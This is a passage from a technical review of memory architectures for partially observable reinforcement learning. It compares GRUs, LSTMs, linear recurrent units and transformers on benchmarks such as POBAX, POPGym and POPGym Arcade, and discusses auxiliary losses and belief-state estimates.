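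None of the agents in the study had a memory trained on reward alone, so the study doesn't compare supervised memory with memory trained on reward. The main text describes the GRU with the raw output as learning jointly with the trading policy, but according to the appendix, that GRU learns by predicting the next price. The networks also differed in size, and the forecasting GRU read a window of 50 past prices, compared with 10 or 20 for the others. The reported spread is between test episodes, and the study gives no measure of how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

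Macrì and colleagues compared the GRU's probabilities with the exact belief, which they could calculate because they had built the simulator. With a window of 10 prices, the GRU misplaced about 9% of the probability on average. A window of 20 reduced this to 7%, but a window of 100, despite containing more information, raised it to 12%. With a fixed amount of training, the GRU apparently couldn't make good use of the longer history.

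The belief agent earned 23% as much as the agent that knew the true level. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no agent can infer the level with certainty from prices. The study did not include an agent trading on the exact belief, which would have shown how much of the gap was due to the GRU.

Real markets don't reveal the true level, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate two regimes from real prices. They trained agents on several days of prices for Intel shares and a semiconductor fund, then tested them on the following day. The agent given regime probabilities made a profit, while the agent given the raw output lost money, as did two conventional strategies. The test covered only one day, and the profitable agent's average reward per step was only slightly larger than its standard error. The test shows that the method can run on real data, but it is little evidence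 that the method would be profitable.

### Choosing a signal

An extra loss is most likely to improve memory if its target depends on the information the agent needs to keep, and does so soon after the agent receives it. This helps explain why different signals do well in different tasks.

Reward alone can be enough when it arrives often and the agent needs to remember little, as in most of Kar and colleagues' tasks. It can also be enough when trying out information carries no penalty, as with the free sphinx. If rewards are rare but observations are clean and predictable, the MiniGrid results favour predicting the next observation. If observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail, predicting the next features is safer. Ni and colleagues give the same advice for sparse rewards and noisy tasks, but call it preliminary.

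Supervision from the true state has the clearest advantage when a cue appears briefly, takes effort to obtain and is absent from later observations. This supervision requires a simulator or labelled data, and a person or an algorithm must select the relevant part of the state. Believer learned that selection from rewards, while Nasir and colleagues wrote it into a template.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an extra loss on memory. The loss can also improve the encoding of the current observation, and an agent that learns faster for that reason will collect more useful experience, which also trains its memory. To separate these effects, an experimenter could train two versions of the same recurrent agent with the extra loss. In one, the loss's gradient would reach both the current observation's encoder and the earlier memory updates. In the other, the gradient would stop at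 m_{t−1}, so only the control loss could change what the agent stored at earlier steps. If both versions earned the same reward, better memory training would not explain the gain from the extra loss.

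## Which memory architectures work best: benchmark comparisons

Researchers usually compare memory architectures by training otherwise similar agents on the same tasks and ranking them by reward. A network can rank high because it holds information for a long time, holds a lot at once, or is easy to train. Only the first two concern what the memory can store, and a GRU may do well on one and badly on the other.

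### Why a higher score need not mean better memory

Tao and colleagues use simulated robots to demonstrate the problem. They gave the full state to an agent without memory, and only positions or only velocities to a GRU agent. The GRU agent did better more often than not, for example on a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker whose velocities it couldn't observe. Recovering the missing variables would only have given it information the memoryless agent already had, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way.

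General settings also affected the scores. In a maze, agents did better when they collected experience from 256 copies of the maze at once instead of 64, with the same total number of steps. Wider networks did better on the walker.

Tao and colleagues therefore require a benchmark task to be "memory improvable", meaning that agents given more information about the state clearly outscore agents given less, with everything else roughly equal. Adding memory should then raise an agent's performance from the lower score towards the higher one. In Battleship, for example, the higher score comes from a "perfect memory" version that displays all earlier hits and misses as well as the result of the last shot, which is the most that any memory could recover. Displaying the ships themselves would set a target that no memory agent could reach.

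They distinguish eight kinds of partial observability, and their benchmark suite, POBAX, includes tasks for five of them:

| What makes the state hard to observe | Tasks in POBAX |
|---|---|
| Something blocks the view | robots seen through a camera; Crafter, a survival game, with the inventory hidden |
| Objects must be tracked | T-maze, RockSample, Crafter |
| The agent doesn't know where it is or how the space is laid out | two mazes, Battleship, Crafter |
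| Positions or velocities are missing | two robots with velocities only, two seen through a camera |
| The layout changes between episodes | mazes, Battleship |
| Noise in the sensor readings | none, because memoryless agents already do well |
| Unknown opponents | none; other benchmarks cover them |
| A long random sequence to memorize | none, because it tests only memory length |

Training on POBAX took from 1 million steps in the T-maze to 500 million in Crafter. The GRU agents, with and without the extra loss, and the transformer all scored between the floor and the ceiling, so a GRU's memory is useful on these tasks but could be improved. POBAX reports learning curves for each task but no overall ranking. It provides little evidence about long delays because its T-maze corridor has only 10 squares.

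Some of the ceilings don't meet the requirement that everything else be equal. In both RockSample tasks and both velocity-only tasks, the agent with more information had a recurrent network, while the floor agent had no memory. Part of the difference in their performance may come from the network, as it did in the robot experiment.

### Earlier rankings

Before 2021, ordinary recurrent agents tended to lose to methods designed for one type of partially observable problem. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) showed that careful choices of architecture and settings could reverse this. Compared with six specialized methods across 21 environments, its recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher scores on 18. The software supports both LSTMs and GRUs, so the result is evidence for recurrent memory in general and doesn't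 show that GRUs are better than LSTMs. In most of the environments, the hidden part is a task variant chosen at the start of each episode, so the memory has to identify one fact and keep it.

Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023), in *POPGym*, ran a much larger comparison, with 13 architectures on 15 tasks at three difficulty levels. Each agent trained three times with proximal policy optimization for 15 million steps, except for one architecture that had 10 million. Scores lie between −1 and 1. These are the averages for nine of the architectures:

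| Architecture | All tasks | Without mazes |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| Recurrent network whose units feed back only to themselves | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Simple recurrent network without gates | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| Convolution with a window of four steps | 0.233 | 0.219 |
| Stack of the last four observations | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Transformer variant with a fixed-size memory | 0.138 | 0.202 |
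| No memory | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| State-space model (S4D) | −0.180 | −0.119 |

The GRU ranked first, but its lead over the next architecture falls from 0.090 to 0.024 when the mazes are excluded. The mazes are a poor test of memory, because the memoryless agent beat every memory network on almost all of them. Morad and colleagues suggest that this agent learned to follow walls.

Many of the other tasks don't need a long memory either. The convolution with a four-step window scored almost as high as the LSTM. It even had the best score on the easy level of Concentration, the card-matching game, at 0.253. The GRU scored −0.039 and the memoryless agent scored −0.050.

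The state-space model ranked low mainly because its weights often grew during training until the program crashed. Morad and colleagues chose settings by trial and error on two of the tasks, then used them for all architectures. This favours networks that train well without individual tuning, and the GRU appears to be one of them. Their score also uses the best average reward at any point in training, which favours runs that fluctuate.

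Results on Battleship depend heavily on the setup. On the easy level of POPGym's version, the GRU scored −0.320 and the memoryless agent −0.325, while in POBAX's version memory clearly helps. Tao and colleagues attribute such conflicts to small differences in testing and to untuned settings. They tried 24 combinations of learning rate and λ for their GRU agent. The tasks also differ in how they handle repeated shots. POPGym penalizes an agent for firing at the same square twice, so the agent must remember all its shots, whereas POBAX blocks repeated shots, which leaves the agent less to remember.

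### Separating memory from ease of training

A later benchmark makes it possible to measure how much of a low score comes from poor memory. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten video games that exist in a fully observed and a partially observed version. The two versions have the same rules, actions and image size. They define two measures:

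```
observability gap = (memory agent, full view) − (memory agent, partial view)
memory bias       = (memory agent, full view) − (memoryless agent, full view)
```

A large gap means the agent fails to recover information that the partial view leaves out. A negative bias means adding the memory network lowers the score even when there is nothing to remember, which suggests the network makes training harder. The partial-view score equals the memoryless agent's full-view score plus the bias minus the gap.

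They trained seven memory networks five times each. One was a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a relative of the state-space models whose memory consists of complex numbers that fade and rotate at learned rates. On the easy level of their Battleship game, the results included:

| Network | Full view | Partial view | Memory bias | Observability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 | n/a | n/a |
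| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.50 | 0.07 |
| minGRU | 0.63 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The transformer scored lowest with the partial view, but it did almost as badly when it could see the whole board, so its main problem was learning the game at all rather than remembering what it had seen. The small gap between its two scores doesn't show that its memory was good, because an agent that scores 0.20 with full information can't drop much further.

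The gap between the GRU's full-view and partial-view scores varied a lot between games. On the easy level of Minesweeper, it scored 0.70 with the full view and 0.63 with the partial one. In Navigator, which requires the agent to build a map, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.44. The LRU had nearly the same scores in both games. Across all games, every memory network had a negative average bias, and the LRU had the highest partial-view return. Wang and colleagues warn that the LRU's lead may not hold with other implementations or settings.

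In two of the games, a larger memory vector tended to reduce the gap, while adding layers beyond a point made the bias worse. More capacity can therefore make a network harder to train, and a comparison at a single size tests only one compromise between capacity and ease of training.

Retaining information can also do harm. In the fully observed games, old frames still influenced the agents' value estimates, although the current frame contained everything relevant. Adding noise to one frame of a pole-balancing game could still change an LRU agent's action 100 steps later. An early noisy frame also changed a GRU agent's later behaviour.

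### How long and how much

Two POPGym tasks separate how long an agent must remember something from how much it must remember. In Repeat First, the agent sees one of four values with a signal to remember it, and must keep reporting that value as more values appear. It has to hold 2 bits for the whole episode. In Repeat Previous, described earlier, the agent must name the value from k steps ago, so it has to keep the last k values in order. This takes 2k bits, but the agent can discard each value after k steps.

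*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, whose frozen networks served as a control for probes, also contains one of the most informative comparisons between a GRU and an LRU. Agents trained ten times on each of 18 POPGym settings for 20 million steps. The study also included a simpler network that has no gates. It mixes a fixed share of a new tanh value into its memory at each step. Random guessing earns about −0.5:

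| Task and level | GRU | LRU | Network without gates | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat First, medium | 0.66 | −0.50 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Repeat First, hard | −0.49 | −0.59 | 0.34 | −0.58 |
| Repeat Previous, easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.36 |
| Repeat Previous, medium | −0.39 | 1.00 | −0.21 | −0.51 |
| Repeat Previous, hard | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.50 |

The GRU did much better than the LRU at keeping one value among distractions, but much worse at keeping many recent values. The network without gates was best at the first task but failed even the easy level of the second.

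The update rules may explain these results. Each unit of an LRU multiplies its old value by a fixed complex number and adds the new input. The values fade and rotate at different rates, so a weighted sum of enough units can pick out the input from k steps ago. To do the same, a GRU would have to learn to pass values from one group of units to another at every step. In Repeat First, however, a single LRU layer adds every later value in the same way as the first and cannot shut the later ones out. A second LRU layer could solve this, because the layers between the two can detect the signal to remember, but training did not produce that solution. A GRU can close its gate after the first value, and a tanh unit with strong feedback can resist later inputs.

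Two tasks, Repeat First and Repeat Previous, largely decide the overall ranking. The LRU averaged 0.458 over the 18 settings and the GRU about 0.435. When the scores for each task's three levels are added up, the GRU leads by 1.26 on Repeat First and the LRU by 1.64 on Repeat Previous. Their totals over the other 12 settings differ by only 0.04, so the GRU would have ranked higher by a clear margin if Repeat Previous had been left out.

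The ranking changes again on other sets of tasks. On seven robot control tasks with missing positions or velocities, the GRU averaged 842.8 and the LRU 831.9. On four of the arcade games, the GRU averaged 0.676 and the LRU 0.624, although the LRU came first in the larger arcade comparison.

In the study's test of memory duration alone, the agent sees one bit, then a series of zeros, and must report the bit at the end. Over five runs, the GRU was always right with delays of up to 128 steps and the LRU with delays of up to 512. The LRU can therefore hold information for a long time, and its weakness in Repeat First occurs when other inputs arrive during the delay.

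The GRU's limit of 128 steps probably comes from training rather than capacity, since a single GRU unit with suitable weights can hold a bit indefinitely. A GRU with its recurrent weights frozen at random values also managed 128 steps, which supports this explanation because it shows that training those weights brought no measurable benefit. Training did help the LRU, whose frozen version managed only 256 steps.

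On the broader sets of tasks, frozen GRUs reached between 89% and 95% of the trained GRUs' average scores. Frozen LRUs reached 95% of the trained LRUs' average score on the robot tasks and slightly outscored them on the other two sets. Tasks on which a frozen memory does as well as a trained one don't measure how well an architecture learns what to remember.

POPGym also tests counting with Count Recall, in which the agent must report how often it has seen a given value. On the easy level, Morad and colleagues measured scores of 0.509 for the LSTM, 0.177 for the GRU and −0.847 for an agent without memory. This fits the theory that an LSTM can keep adding to a total while a GRU unit saturates. On the medium level, however, the two networks had almost the same score, −0.538 and −0.528.

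*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why networks like the LRU succeed. It constructs linear filters and proves that they track a fast-changing hidden state when the state changes almost deterministically or when the agent's actions control the changes. The proof shows that suitable linear memories exist for those problems, but not that reward-based training finds them.

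### Where transformers stand

A transformer can look up a distant observation directly, so it should do well when an agent must remember a cue for a long time. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma, Eysenbach and Bacon, 2023) tested this by separating two delays: the time between an observation and the decision that requires it, and the time between an action and the reward it leads to. The second delay makes it hard to tell which action deserves the credit. In the ordinary T-maze, the agent must remember the sign but sees it without doing anything. If it first had to walk away from the junction to read the sign, it would also have to learn that this detour caused the later reward. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, transformers were effective at remembering but could not assign credit correctly to past actions. This doesn't imply that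 a GRU assigns credit any better.

The GRU has often done better in direct comparisons. *RLBenchNet* (2025) cites results from an earlier benchmark, Memory Gym, in which a well-tuned GRU outperformed Transformer-XL on tasks with no fixed end. Transformer-XL stores results from earlier segments, but it can still look back only a limited number of steps.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares a GRU with a transformer and a state-space model in agents that must perform new tasks without further training. The agents controlled a simulated walker whose observations flicker, and each memory held 1,024 numbers. Replacing the GRU with either alternative lowered performance in every case. The method estimates long-run outcomes by multiplying the outputs of two networks, each of which can have its own memory. The alternatives worked reasonably well when only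 one network used them, but training collapsed when neither network used a GRU, so the GRU's advantage in that case was that it was easier to train.

Such rankings also depend on what the researchers hold equal. Morad and colleagues gave each architecture a memory of 256 numbers, which limited transformer variants that store a matrix to 16 × 16. Tao and colleagues instead matched the transformer's parameter count to the GRU agent's in several of the larger POBAX tasks. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) matches width and depth, so its GRU has about 1.3 million fewer parameters than its transformers, which have roughly 3.2 million. No single choice is fair to every architecture, because a transformer's memory grows with the number of steps it stores while a GRU's does not.

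### Storing an estimate and its uncertainty

The architectures so far leave the network to organize its own memory. Xiao instead gives part of it a fixed meaning. Belief-State RWKV builds on RWKV, a recurrent network that trains in parallel like a transformer but has a fixed-size memory. The policy receives an estimate μ and a measure of uncertainty Σ, which come from two running summaries:

```
p_t = A₁ p_{t−1} + B₁ x_t          summary of the readings
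q_t = A₂ q_{t−1} + B₂ φ(x_t)       summary of a function of them, such as their squares
μ_t = f(p_t)                       estimate
Σ_t = g(p_t, q_t)                  uncertainty
```

Suppose the A and B values are all 1 and φ squares its input. The two sets of readings compared earlier (1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 2.5, −0.9, 1.4) have the same mean, but their squares add up to 3.02 and 9.02, which gives standard deviations of about 0.08 and 1.4. A policy that receives the mean and standard deviation can answer immediately in the first case and wait for more evidence in the second.

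Xiao tested this on the noisy-readings task described earlier. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.05 for each step of waiting. The test used simple RWKV-style running summaries instead of the full network, with three training runs per method. The version with uncertainty earned almost the same as one with only a plain summary. The plain summary gained a little by answering earlier when readings were clear, while the version with uncertainty gained a little by waiting longer as the noise increased. On the noisiest training episodes, the version with uncertainty led by only 0.822 to 0.820.

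This task is a poor way to compare memory architectures. A memoryless agent earned 0.909, only 0.015 less than the best memory agent, probably because it could wait for a reading far from zero and then answer. Memory therefore has little room to improve the score by the standard of Tao and colleagues. Xiao also did not test a GRU, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explicit uncertainty estimate is better than what a GRU would learn to store.

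Two extensions brought no further gain. Letting the uncertainty control how much new information entered the memory reduced the score on unusually noisy episodes from 0.650 to 0.643, the same as for the plain summary. A version with an extra loss that trained the estimate and its uncertainty to match the exact belief scored 0.634, which suggests that it overfit to the noise levels in training.
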